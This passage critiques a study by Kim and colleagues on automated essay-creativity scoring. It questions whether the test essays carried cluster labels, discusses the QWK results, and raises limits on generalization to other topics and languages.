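The near-perfect results of the cluster-trained models suggest that the test essays also had cluster labels instead of human scores, though Kim and colleagues do not say so. It would be surprising if models trained without human scores matched human raters better than models trained on them. Two of the cluster-trained models classified every ASAP test essay correctly as creative or not. But the program labeled every essay in the ASAP creative cluster 4 or 5, while the average human score for those essays was only 3.56. A model that learned the labels perfectly would score them at least 0.44 points too high on average. If the test essays did have cluster labels, the last column shows how well the models learned the program's sorting and is weak evidence of agreement with people.

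On ASAP, the average human creativity score rose from 1.99 in the non-creative cluster to 2.93 in the conventional one and 3.56 in the creative one. But more than half of the human score came from qualities such as logic and grammar, so the clusters may partly reflect overall essay quality rather than creativity.

The evidence from the models trained on human scores is more reliable. Their QWKs of 0.72 and 0.85 are high, but they are for the same broad creativity score. When the researchers tested content, organization and expression separately, two of these models reached QWKs of only 0.22 to 0.44. The researchers could not test novelty of ideas on its own because too few essays had the highest score.

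Kim and colleagues also tested their scorers only on the writing tasks used in training, so a model could learn which arguments about library censorship earned high scores without learning anything useful about a different topic. Ocsai agreed less with human raters on the Italian answers, which is a reason for caution even with short ideas. The clustering method needs no human scores, so a school could run it on a new assignment, but it needs enough essays to form meaningful clusters. Kim and colleagues had 1,800 essays on library censorship, far more than a single class could provide.
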